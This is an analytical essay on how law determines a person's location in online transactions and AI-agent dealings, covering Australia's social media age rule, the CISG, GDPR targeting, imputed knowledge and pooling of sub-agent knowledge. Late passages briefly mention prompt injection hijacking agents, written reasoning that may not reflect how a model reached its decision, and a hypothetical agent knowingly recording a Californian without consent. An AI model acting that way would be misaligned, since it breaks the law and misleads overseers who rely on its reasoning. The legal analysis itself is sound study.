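Australia has taken a more flexible approach to social media. Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australian children under 16 from having accounts. A platform therefore has to consider a user's age and whether she lives in Australia. If it checks ages only in Australia, a fifteen-year-old in Perth may try to avoid the check by appearing to be in Singapore.

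eSafety recommends several ways to deal with this. Corrs' summary includes VPN detection services and watching for multiple accounts created from the same device or IP address. AEI's *Identifying under 16s for social media management the Australian way* adds the device's location services, its language and time settings, phone numbers and information suggesting a usual address in Australia. These resemble the clues that Utah's lawyers wanted websites to compare, but Australia's statute asks only for reasonable steps.

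Platforms choose their own methods, as the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026) explains that the guidance doesn't prescribe or endorse any particular technology. eSafety also doesn't expect platforms to catch everyone. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, thought attempts to get around the rules were "likely to take place", according to ACS's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*. eSafety expects platforms to respond by checking users again "when necessary".

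A social network usually has much better evidence of a user's location than Aylo has of an anonymous visitor's. The fifteen-year-old in Perth may have spent two years posting about her school and following classmates. If she turns on a VPN today, that history still points to Perth. If her account is new, the platform may have only her device, phone number and settings to go on.

The early results were poor, although they provide little evidence about the location measures. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety's March compliance update, reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. One child may have several accounts. In eSafety's survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share who said their child had an account on at least one platform fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But among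 parents whose child had already been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, about seven in ten said the child still had an account there.

The most common explanation, given by about two thirds of the parents whose children had kept an account, was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify her age. A child who hasn't been asked doesn't need a VPN to keep her account. eSafety's four main observations were about weak age checks, including some that children could retake until they passed, and poor ways to report underage users. None was specifically about hidden locations.

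In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, eSafety reported significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its later evaluation, also based on the first three months, found that most under-16s who already had accounts had kept them or made new ones, mainly because platforms had failed to check ages effectively. eSafety cautioned that this evaluation did not assess whether any platform had broken the law. If platforms tighten their age checks, more children will have a reason to hide their location, and later reviews will better test the steps meant to prevent this.

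### Which rule could an agent follow?

These rules differ in how much they leave to the company and in how safe a company is once it has followed them.

| Rule | Who chooses the method | What happens if evidence conflicts | Does compliance protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anne Frank Fonds* | The publisher, subject to a court's view of what is state of the art | The CJEU gave no method for combining clues | Yes, even if some people use a VPN |
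| *Google v CNIL* | The search engine, subject to review by a national court | Not addressed | Yes, unless a national authority orders worldwide removal |
| *Spanski* | The broadcaster | Not addressed | The court left this open |
| EU VAT | The seller, from the EU's list | Two matching items are enough, even against a third | Yes, unless there are signs of abuse |
| Australia's minimum age | The platform | eSafety expects another check "when necessary" | Only if all the steps together were reasonable, which a court may decide |

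An AI agent could apply the VAT rule almost without help. It can count matching pieces of evidence, ask for another when they conflict and keep a record of the result. The seller knows at the time of sale whether it has enough. But once enough pieces match, the agent has no reason to look further, even if a contradictory IP address suggests that the customer has moved. A rule that required it to resolve every contradiction would be more accurate but would delay many ordinary sales.

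Under the Australian standard, a platform has a reason to investigate such contradictions and to adopt better tools as they become available, but it can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. eSafety considers all of a platform's steps together and gives more weight to its systems and processes than to the number of accounts it has removed. If the case goes to court, judges decide what was reasonable, taking into account the service and what was technically feasible. An agent could collect the clues that eSafety lists, but it couldn't tell from them alone whether a court would be satisfied.

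The same is true of a state-of-the-art geo-block, because what counts as state of the art depends partly on which tools are available and what they cost. A deployer would have to review its agent's methods from time to time and keep evidence of what it considered. Similarly, Australia's eSafety already wants platforms to document their internal testing and seek external audits or independent validation, according to AEI.

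## When does the law disregard a hidden location or a transit point?

An agent that follows the EU's VAT rule still has to collect evidence of where its customer is. Some laws require much less of this work because they depend only on what the parties told each other, depend on whom a business was trying to reach, or disregard places that data merely passes through.

### What the parties disclosed

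The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) is a treaty that sets common rules for sales between businesses in different countries. It generally applies if the seller and the buyer have their places of business in two countries that have joined it. Article 1(2) prevents a firm from coming under the treaty without knowing that the other side is abroad. The fact that the two places are in different countries "is to be disregarded whenever this fact does not appear" from the contract, the parties' dealings or information they disclosed before or when they made the contract.

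Suppose the furniture shop's agent orders fabric from an online storefront that quotes dollar prices and gives no address. The seller is in Portugal. If nothing before the order indicated that the seller was abroad, the CISG doesn't apply. This could matter if the fabric arrives with a small flaw. New York's sales law, if it governs the order, generally lets a buyer reject goods for any defect, whereas the CISG lets a buyer cancel only for a serious one.

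Article 1(2) of the CISG protects parties who rely on what looks like a domestic deal, according to the UN trade law commission's digest of court decisions (UNCITRAL, 2016). Whoever argues that the CISG doesn't apply for this reason must prove that the deal's international character wasn't apparent, so the shop's agent should keep a copy of the storefront's pages. The shop doesn't have to investigate the seller, but it can't ignore a Portuguese address that the seller gave before the sale.

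The United Nations Electronic Communications Convention, a later treaty that far fewer countries have joined, goes further. Article 6 presumes that a firm's place of business is "the location indicated by that party", unless the other side shows that the firm doesn't do business from there. The shop's agent could therefore ask the seller for its location and normally rely on the answer.

Article 6 also gives little weight to technical clues. A location isn't a place of business merely because a party's computer equipment is there, or because other people can reach its system from there. A domain name or email address connected to a country doesn't by itself create a presumption that the party's place of business is in that country. So the servers in Ohio alone wouldn't give the shop a place of business there, and a web address ending in ".pt" wouldn't establish that a seller was in Portugal.

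Neither treaty generally covers things people buy for their own household, such as a lamp for the woman's flat. Both apply mainly to businesses, which can choose the governing law in their contract.

### Whom the business aimed at

For consumers, the answer under EU law often depends on what the trader was trying to do. An older European treaty let consumers sue in their own country only if, among other things, they had taken the steps needed to make the contract there. The EU later dropped that condition. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010) that the internet had made it harder to determine where a consumer took those steps. The replacement rule depends on whether the trader does business in the consumer's country or "directs" its activities there.

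Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a voyage on a German company's freighter through another firm's website. Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, booked rooms at an Austrian hotel. If each trader had directed its activities to its customer's country, Mr Pammer could sue in Austria and the hotel would have to sue Mr Heller in Germany.

The court held that a trader directs its activities to a country only if it was "minded to conclude a contract" with consumers there. Having a website that people there can open isn't enough, and the evidence of the trader's intention must date from before the contract.

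| Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clear sign of intention | Naming a country where the trader offers its goods; paying a search engine to bring in consumers from other countries |
| Can count, possibly in combination | A foreign language or currency that customers can choose; a phone number with an international code; a foreign or neutral domain such as ".eu" or ".com"; directions from other countries; reviews by foreign customers |
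| Not enough | A website that people abroad can open; an email or postal address; the trader's own usual language and currency |

The court left the final decision to the national courts but saw several signs that the hotel had aimed at customers outside Austria. The freighter voyage's route from Europe to the Far East counted as evidence but wasn't enough by itself, because a company could offer such a voyage to Germans alone. A trader can check nearly everything in the table without locating any visitors.

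The GDPR uses a similar test for businesses that have no establishment in the EU. Article 3(2) applies to the personal data of people "who are in the Union" if the business uses it in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there. In 2019 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said the part about offering services covers businesses that target people in the EU "intentionally, rather than inadvertently or incidentally".

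One of its examples is a Turkish website that prints family photo albums. The site works in four EU languages, accepts euros and delivers to Germany, France and the Benelux countries, so the GDPR applies to the data it handles for those sales. The site still has to know which customers are in the EU, or treat all of them as if they were. The aiming test therefore removes the need to find out where customers are mainly for businesses that aren't trying to reach that place.

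### People outside the target group

The EDPB also describes an Australian news service that accepts only subscribers with Australian phone numbers. A subscriber goes on holiday to Germany and keeps using the service. The GDPR doesn't apply to the service's use of her data, because the company was aiming at people in Australia and didn't have to cut her off when she left. This case closely resembles the recorded call. Although the phone number doesn't reliably show where the subscriber is, it is good evidence of whom the company meant to serve.

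A consumer whom the trader didn't target loses the special rule in *Pammer* and usually has to sue in the trader's country. The woman's brother in Munich could lose more. The shop isn't offering him anything, and noting one remark about his surgery is hardly monitoring. If the shop has no establishment in the EU, the GDPR therefore probably doesn't apply to what the transcript says about him, and the shop doesn't need to find out where he is.

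The rule on monitoring is stricter because it doesn't expressly require an intention to target anyone. The EDPB says that not all online data collection counts as monitoring, and that regulators should look at why the business collects the data and whether it builds profiles. Its examples of monitoring include behavioural advertising, regular reports on someone's health, and geolocation, particularly for marketing. If the shop's agent kept a profile of everyone mentioned in its calls, including their health and movements, the law might cover the brother after all. An agent that continuously tracked people to know which laws applied could also be monitoring them, though a single lookup probably wouldn't count.

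### Places that data only passes through

When someone in Newark places a bet with a casino in Atlantic City, the data may pass through Philadelphia. Neither the gambler nor the casino chooses that route, and it can change from minute to minute. If each place on the route could apply its own law, a bet that is lawful in New Jersey could become unlawful because network congestion sent the data through another state.

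Congress dealt with this in 2006. The United States Code's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2015) bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for bets that are illegal where someone makes or receives them. It adds that "intermediate routing of electronic data shall not determine the location" of a bet. But bets within a single state are exempt only if the state requires location checks "reasonably designed to block access" by people elsewhere. The casino can therefore ignore the routing of data through Philadelphia, but it must still check that the gambler is in New Jersey.

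An older statute, the Wire Act of 1961, restricts the use of interstate wires for betting and has no such clause. The Department of Justice's *Whether Use of the Internet and Out-of-State Processors to Sell Lottery Tickets* (2011) considered the two statutes together after states proposed to sell lottery tickets online to people within their borders. The department avoided the conflict by concluding that the Wire Act covered only sports betting, a view it abandoned in 2018. Business Law Today points out that the 2011 conclusion left open whether the Wire Act applies to sports bets that start and end in one state but cross another on the way.

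US export rules also disregard some transit points. Sending controlled technology to another country is normally an export, so an email between two American offices could be an export if it passed through a foreign server. Since 2016 the Commerce Department's regulations have excluded unclassified data that the sender protects with strong end-to-end encryption and doesn't intentionally store in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the key. The exclusion can cover an agent that only forwards an encrypted file. It may not apply if the agent has to read the file on a supplier's servers abroad, because the supplier may then have access to the unencrypted text.

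The GDPR also gives limited weight to a supplier's location. According to the EDPB, a business outside the EU doesn't come under the regulation simply because it hires an EU company to process its data. The shop could therefore store the woman's recording with a firm in Frankfurt without becoming subject to the GDPR for that reason. The Frankfurt firm would have its own duties, including following rules on security and on sending data out of the EU.

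### The recorded call

None of this protects the shop from California's wiretap statute, which covers communications received in the state even if the caller wasn't targeting California and had no sign that the woman was there. But a legislature could write a recording law in any of these ways.

Under a disclosure rule, the shop could follow Texas law unless something in the call or its earlier dealings with her pointed to California. A rule like Article 6 would be stricter. It would probably treat the area code like a domain name, which creates no presumption by itself, and the agent would have to ask her where she was before it could rely on a presumption.

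Under an aiming rule, the result would depend on where the shop directed its business. A shop that sold only to Texans and called only Texan numbers would be in the same position as the Australian news service. One that advertised and delivered in Los Angeles would have a much weaker argument, even if it believed this customer was in Texas.

A routing rule could remove only Ohio, and perhaps not even that, because the agent composes its half of the conversation on the Ohio servers, which arguably makes them one end of the call rather than a point along the way. In any case, the shop already knows where the servers are, and no routing rule can help it find the woman at the other end.

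### One agent buying from another

Suppose the Portuguese fabric firm also uses an agent, which sends the shop's agent a data field containing the firm's address in Porto. No human at the shop reads it. The test in Article 1(2) of the CISG is what appeared from the dealings or the information disclosed, so the address probably counts and the treaty applies. Two agents could settle most such questions by stating their users' places of business at the start. This takes almost no effort, and the Electronic Communications Convention would let each side rely on the other's statement.

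If the fabric firm sells through a Canadian platform, the shop also has to know whether its contract is with the platform or the firm. UNCITRAL notes that the CISG doesn't answer this, so a court must look to other law. UNIDROIT (1983), an intergovernmental body that drafts private law treaties, proposed a rule for hidden principals in a convention on agency that few countries have ratified. If the buyer neither knew nor ought to have known that the seller was acting for someone else, that convention applies only if the buyer and that seller are in different countries. In this example, the shop would look at Canada instead of Portugal. The rule works for a platform company, but software has no place of business, so a shop dealing with an AI agent still has to identify a firm behind it.

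A rule based on whom a business targets can make the other side's location unimportant. Suppose a woman in Munich sends an agent running in Virginia to buy a lamp from the shop. The agent writes in English, pays in dollars and has the lamp sent to a friend in Brooklyn. If the shop doesn't otherwise seek customers in the EU, it has no reason under the GDPR to find out where the agent's user is. If the agent instead asks for delivery to Munich and the shop's agent agrees once, the sale may still be incidental. But if the shop's agent agrees to every such request, the shop is in practice offering delivery to Germany, which the EDPB lists as a sign of targeting.

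### Objections

A disclosure rule can reward people who hide their location or lie about it. The Portuguese firm might leave its address off the storefront because it prefers American sales law. The treaties limit this somewhat. The firm would have to prove that its location hadn't been apparent, and Article 6 lets only "another party" disprove a stated location, so a party that lied about its location can't later rely on the true one. Article 7 of the United Nations convention also preserves any other law that penalises false statements or requires a party to disclose where it is.

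These safeguards work best when the lie harms the other party, who then has a reason to challenge it, and they fail when the lie suits both sides. The customer in Crimea who misled Swedbank Latvia wanted the payments to go through, and the bank earned fees from them. Sanctions law would achieve little if it accepted whatever location the customer gave, and the CJEU rejected the green-box declaration in the Anne Frank case for much the same reason.

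It is hard to tell which countries a company is aiming at when its agent will serve anyone. *Pammer* treats a choice of foreign languages as possible evidence that a trader wants customers from abroad. On an ordinary website, somebody at the firm has to decide to offer German, but a modern agent answers in German because a customer wrote to it in German. If those replies count as evidence of aiming, nearly every shop with such an agent aims at the whole world, but if they don't, a company can serve thousands of Germans and say it never had Germany in mind.

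Better evidence would be the choices the shop still has to make itself, such as where it advertises, where it delivers and which taxes it is set up to charge. In *Pammer*, where another firm ran the website, the court also told national judges to ask whether the trader "was or should have been aware" of that firm's international business. By analogy, a shop whose sales records showed a hundred deliveries to Munich could hardly claim not to know that its agent had made them.

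The most serious objection to an aiming rule is that people lose protection because nobody was thinking of them. The Court of Justice accepted in *Pammer* that consumer protection isn't absolute. A tourist who chose a foreign service can often live with that service's law, but the brother in Munich made no such choice and may not even know that the shop holds a record of his surgery. The rule spares the shop an intrusive search for his location, but it also removes the GDPR rights he could have used to see the record or have it erased.

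## What do AI agents know about location today, and whose knowledge is it in law?

Whether a business broke a law often depends on what it knew, or should have known, about where someone was. If an AI agent talks to the customers, the answer depends partly on what information the agent receives. Most agents receive a little information about their own user's location and no reliable information about anyone else's.

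### What the agent receives

AI developers provide fields for the user's location mainly so that an agent can find local search results. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for companies that build on its models, lists country, city, region and time zone, all optional. Anthropic's *Web search tool* has the same four fields. The company that builds the agent fills them in. Anthropic rejects country codes it doesn't support, but neither developer describes a check that the user is in the place entered.

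The region field can hold "California", which is specific enough for the recorded call. But the field describes the user, who on that call is the furniture shop in New York. Neither search tool has a field for the woman who answers, so the agent can learn where she is only from other sources, such as her own words, a customer file or a lookup.

Consumer apps can estimate a user's location themselves. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location* says that Claude may use a person's IP address to work out her city or region when this helps a feature such as web search, and that she can switch this off. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members' location* says that the company doesn't currently collect precise location data, such as GPS or Wi-Fi data, from people on its team and enterprise plans.

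Anthropic also infers users' country or region to enforce its terms and prevent abuse, and describes this collection as mandatory. It also collects the device's time zone setting under its *Privacy Policy*. The company can therefore have an estimate of a user's location that Claude doesn't have in the conversation.

An intermediary may pass on even less. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai sends a user's questions to other companies' models, along with the date and the user's time zone and likely system of units. It shares the user's city only if the user turns that setting on.

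Location data can also fail to reach a tool. In *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, a developer posted a log in which ChatGPT had sent an outside tool the user's city, region, country, time zone and coordinates. Later requests arrived without any of these, although OpenAI's documentation still listed them as included. A tool that used the country to choose a privacy notice would have needed a fallback.

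| Source of information | What it can contain | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool fields | Country, region, city, time zone | The user |
| Estimate in a consumer app | City or region | The user |
| Saved memory | Facts from earlier conversations, such as a home town | Mostly the user |
| Customer files and lookups | Addresses, phone numbers, estimates from IP addresses | Customers and other contacts |
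| Text of the conversation | Anything anyone mentions | Anyone, including the brother in Munich |

Most of what an agent can learn about a counterparty therefore comes from ordinary text. A capable model may infer a location from that text, but somebody has to give it the text and a reason to look for one.

### A default that supplied the wrong country

An agent sometimes has a location for the user even when the location field is empty. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer posting as davidg707 asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" without giving his location. The model answered that it didn't know. When he made the web search tool available, still without giving a location, the model answered that he was probably in the United States.

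He asked the model why, and it quoted an instruction that placed the user in "an estimated location of United States". A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence, but the settings that OpenAI's server returned to his program also listed the country as US. One person replied that this was expected behaviour and recommended setting the location explicitly. Another poster's test, partly in Japanese, produced no such statement, but it used a different prompt. The developer found he could prevent the default by sending a location setting with no place in it.

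This was one person's experiment, and OpenAI may have changed the default since. It still shows how an agent can start with a false location rather than none. An agent with no location might ask for one, but an agent with an instruction that places a customer from Munich in the United States has no obvious reason to ask, and might explain American refund rules to her. The deployer may not know the instruction exists.

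### Developers' rules on local law

OpenAI's Model Spec, in which the company describes how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. The first version, from May 2024, acknowledged that whether an action is illegal can depend on the jurisdiction. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also wanted its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking the user a question. That principle suits cases where the location is unknown, though it isn't specific to jurisdiction.

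Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws. Claude also shouldn't help a business break consumer protection or privacy law against the business's own users. Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic suggests it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response for the whole group.

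This works well for answers. If someone in an unknown American state asks whether she may record a phone call, Claude can explain that some states require one person's consent and others require everyone's, and the same answer works for users in every state. But the shop's agent has to decide whether to record the call without asking, and it can't treat Texans and Californians differently until it can tell them apart.

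Neither document sets out what an agent should do if it knows what each state requires but not which state a counterparty is in. Anthropic does warn Claude against guessing a user's age from inconclusive evidence, and the same caution would make sense for location.

### Do agents ask which law applies?

The GPT-5.5 experiment tested whether a model would name a country, but not whether it would use the right law. There appears to be no published test of whether agents that take actions ask for the jurisdiction, assume one, or change what they do when they learn it. Legal reasoning benchmarks are a poor substitute because they usually supply the relevant facts and make clear which country's law the question concerns.

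A useful test would have an agent place simulated calls for the furniture shop. In one group of calls, the file would contain only a Texas phone number. In a second, an old email would also mention a move to Sacramento. In a third, before the agent started recording, the woman would say that she was in Sacramento. The researchers would count both the recordings made without consent and the unnecessary questions, since an agent could avoid every violation by questioning everybody.

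They would also have to ask the same model directly what California law requires. If it answered incorrectly, its mistakes on the calls might come from not knowing the law. If it answered correctly but still recorded the woman in Sacramento, it had either missed the clue or failed to act on it.

Such a test would need many calls. An agent that wrongly recorded 3% of Californians would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 calls to California without a mistake. If the shop then used the agent for 10,000 such calls, the agent would make about 300 unlawful recordings.

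### Imputed knowledge

Suppose a human salesman calls the woman for the shop, she tells him she is in Sacramento, and he forgets to tell anyone. In a dispute between her and the shop, the law will normally treat the shop as knowing where she was. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law, a principal has notice of a fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputing the agent's knowledge to the principal.

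One reason the law imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal is that the agent has a duty to pass on information the principal would want, so the law assumes the agent did so. Another is that a business could otherwise stay ignorant by having other people speak for it. But the law generally doesn't impute what an agent knows if the agent is working against the principal or owes somebody else a duty to keep the fact secret.

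An AI agent doesn't fit this rule neatly, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent in the legal sense. A court could still reach the same result by treating the program's records as the shop's own information, much as OFAC did with BitGo's login records. But that would leave open which programs and which information count.

The boundary of a human agent's knowledge is fairly clear, since the salesman has one memory and takes it from job to job. But thousands of copies of an AI model can work for different people at once. One copy might be calling the woman for the shop while another helps her plan a move to Sacramento. If a court treated the model as a single agent, the law would treat the shop as knowing her plans from a conversation it could never have seen. The confidentiality exception might prevent this, but it would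 be simpler to treat each copy as a separate agent.

Training data raises a related problem because the law can impute what a human agent learned before he took the job, provided he still has it in mind. A model may have been trained on a web page that mentions where the woman lives, but nobody at the shop chose that page, and the model may be unable to recall it.

Responsibility for an agent's actions is a separate question, and American law is clearer about it. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained in a 2026 client note that a federal statute from 2000 lets an "electronic agent" form a contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A recent California law also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

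The shop couldn't escape liability for the recording by blaming its agent, but the California law still lets a defendant raise other defences, including evidence about what was foreseeable. If liability required knowledge, the shop could argue that neither it nor the agent knew where the woman was.

Courts also don't always treat an agent and its user as the same person. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had entered customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, the district court rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to access the account. The order is on hold during an appeal. If an agent doesn't automatically inherit its user's permission, a court might also hesitate to treat the user as knowing every fact her agent has.

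### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v. B2C2*

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when computer programs traded with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. He had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, to use if it couldn't find enough market prices.

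In April 2017 an error at the exchange Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. Quoine's software classified some customers as no longer having enough collateral and automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew the buyers were making a mistake. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority examined what Mr Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. If he had chosen the fallback price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and had meant to profit from that mistake, Quoine would have had a much stronger case. He had not done so, and the contracts stood.

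The majority's approach suited these programs because they were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Suppose the shop's programmer had written a simple rule to record every call to a Texas number without asking. A court could ask whether she realised that some of those people would be in California. She probably did, and the shop could hardly call the problem unforeseeable. But the programmer couldn't have known where this particular woman was.

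An agent built on a language model has no comparable programmer. The developer trained the model on text and the shop gave it general instructions, but nobody wrote a rule for this call. If a court looked only for a human who had considered the situation in advance, it might find that neither the developer nor the shop knew where the woman was, even if she had told the agent.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test works better for an AI agent because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer who foresaw the event. But it is difficult to decide which circumstances the imaginary trader knows about. If the court assumes he knows where the woman is, the shop always loses.

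### The UN model law on automated contracts

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a template for their own statutes. It covers AI systems as well as simpler programs. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. Under this rule, a shop can't get out of a sale its AI agent made by arguing that no employee approved it.

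The model law also covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose a customer in Paris, France, orders a sofa, and the shop's agent assumes she is in Paris, Texas, and promises delivery for $40. She can't rely on the promise if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to make it and she knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the shop didn't expect it. A court would probably find that anyone ordering a sofa from across the Atlantic should have been suspicious of a $40 delivery charge.

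This rule depends on what the human customer knew about the shop's expectations. The model law has no general rule for deciding what the shop knew through its agent. If another statute made the shop liable only for knowingly sending goods to France, a court would have to use that statute or the country's ordinary law to decide what the shop knew.

### Can the agent itself know something?

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, so they have to explain how an agent could break a rule that requires knowledge. They argue that the law needn't settle whether an agent has a mind. Courts can't see into human minds either, so they usually infer what a person knew from outward evidence. Courts also attribute knowledge to companies, although philosophers disagree about whether a company can know anything.

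One of their suggestions is that an agent "knows" any information that someone entered into it while it was running. They consider extending this to facts that appeared often in its training data, and compare it to the rule that a corporation has notice of what its own records contain. Without that extension, the agent knows the woman is in Sacramento if she tells it "I'm in Sacramento", but not if those words are only in an email that nobody gave it.

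The suggestion is easy to apply but gives odd results with very long documents. An agent might receive 2,000 pages of customer correspondence with one remark about Sacramento on page 1,400. A human assistant given the same pages might not have read that far. A model processes all of them but may still fail to use the remark, so a court would have to decide whether receiving a fact counts as knowing it.

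Some agents also discard information before the model sees it. With Anthropic's newer search tools, Claude can write a short program that filters search results so that only the relevant parts reach the model. Suppose the shop's agent looks up a dealer in Buffalo to check its opening hours, and the filter removes a line saying that the dealer delivers to Toronto. The model never receives the line, so under this rule it doesn't know that the dealer sells in Canada.

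A developer can also have Anthropic leave the raw results of such a search out of the response, so the shop may have no copy of the page. Filtering saves money and keeps irrelevant text away from the model. But a company that filtered out information about places because it was inconvenient would look much like an exporter that "self-blinds".

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider using an agent's written reasoning as evidence. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. If it includes "she is probably in California, but I'll record anyway", few judges would need more proof. If it doesn't mention California, the agent may still have taken it into account, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore advise caution about clearing an agent only because its reasoning doesn't mention the location.

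Under their last option, which doesn't depend on mental states, an agent would break a version of the law written for AI if it did the forbidden act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. They aren't confident that any one of these methods is best, and think courts might combine several.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), one session compared two ways of attributing mental states. Realists try to find out what a person or system actually had in mind, while interpretivists attribute whatever state best explains the behaviour. Participants split evenly over which approach suits humans, but most preferred some form of interpretivism for AI. Many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at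 all.

If the shop's agent quoted the woman a delivery date for Sacramento and added California sales tax, an interpretivist could say it knew she was in California, because those actions would be hard to explain otherwise. If the agent then recorded her without consent, the shop could hardly argue that the agent thought she was in Texas.

### Comparing an agent with a human

The workshop also considered how careful an agent should have to be. A natural starting point is the care a reasonable person would take. Lawfare cites research in which human jurors and language models, when judging negligence, gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. If few callers ask people where they are, jurors and models might both excuse an agent that doesn't ask, even though the question takes only a few seconds.

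Several scholars think the human standard may be too low for machines that can outperform people. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, proposes calling an AI system unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Under this test, a court wouldn't have to decide what the agent knew.

His standard could weaken for recorded calls as agents replaced people. Suppose human callers unlawfully record 1% of the people they call and AI agents unlawfully record 3%.

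| Share of calls that AI agents make | Combined rate of unlawful recordings |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 2.8% |

An agent with a violation rate of 2.7% is clearly unreasonable when agents make 10% of the calls, but it meets the standard when they make 90%, even though its rate is still nearly three times a human's. The standard also relies on someone counting the violations, and a woman who doesn't know that the shop recorded her won't report it.

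Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, another legal scholar, has suggested that courts judge both the AI system and its developer. The more reasonably the system behaved, the less care a court would demand from the developer. For a location mistake, a court would also have to consider the shop that deployed the agent, because the shop decides which customer files the agent can open.

### "I'm in Berlin today"

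So far the shop has had one agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. A main agent splits a job into parts and gives each to a sub-agent, which may be another copy of the same model. Each sub-agent sees only the instructions and files it receives, and usually returns a short result instead of everything it read.

Suppose the shop has a service sub-agent that answers emails and a sales sub-agent that sends offers by text message. A customer from Dallas writes, "I'm in Berlin today, so please deliver the lamp on Friday." The service sub-agent changes the delivery date and passes on only the new date. Five hours later the sales sub-agent, whose file contains her Dallas address, texts her an offer. Suppose also that an invented law forbids sending such texts to anyone physically in Germany who hasn't agreed to receive them, and that the sender is liable only if it knew the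 recipient was there.

If the court keeps the sub-agents' knowledge separate, the shop isn't liable. The service sub-agent knew where she was but sent no offer, and the sales sub-agent sent the offer without knowing where she was. If the court pools their knowledge, the shop knew both facts and is liable.

American courts have disagreed about whether to pool human employees' knowledge when deciding what a company knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller cheques at once. The bank was required to report these withdrawals but didn't. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, partly because a company could otherwise avoid knowledge by dividing up its work.

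In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge to prove that the contractor Science Applications International Corporation had knowingly made false claims. The more blame a law attaches to knowledge, the harder it is to justify combining facts that no single person had connected.

A court could instead ask what a reasonable system would have passed on. The service sub-agent had already used the word "Berlin" to change a delivery, so it could easily have added a note that the customer was abroad until Friday. The table shows how the three approaches differ when the facts change.

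| What happened | Knowledge pooled | Knowledge kept separate | What a reasonable system would have passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrived five hours before the text went out | Liable | Not liable | Probably liable, because a short note would have been enough |
| The email arrived two seconds before | Liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| The email was a month old | Not liable, since the shop knew only where she had been | Not liable | Not liable, unless something suggested that she had stayed |
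| A courier company's agent received the email | Depends on whether the pool includes suppliers | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless the courier had agreed to report this |
| She told the sales sub-agent directly | Liable | Liable | Liable |

If the law treated each sub-agent's knowledge separately, a company would benefit from splitting its agents into smaller pieces. A shop could have one sub-agent read every customer's email and keep what it learned from the sub-agent that sends offers. Pooling their knowledge removes that advantage, but it also makes the shop liable when no system could have reacted in time. Pooling would also encourage companies to copy every message to every sub-agent, so that none acted without a fact the company would be treated as knowing.

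That would conflict with ordinary security practice. According to Baker McKenzie, US cybersecurity agencies recommend giving AI agents only the access they need. OpenAI advises developers whose agents use both the public web and private records to search the two in separate requests. It links this advice to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page to take control of an agent. So the sales sub-agent might lack the email for a good reason.

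The reasonable-system test can allow for this because the sales sub-agent needed only a warning that the customer was in Germany, with an end date, and not the email itself. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts should trigger a warning, and a remark that seems irrelevant to a delivery may matter under a law that the service sub-agent has never had to apply. The courts would also have to decide whether to compare the system with a human company or with other software. In many human companies, the person who reschedules a delivery wouldn't think of telling the sales team, but software can easily add a note to every file.

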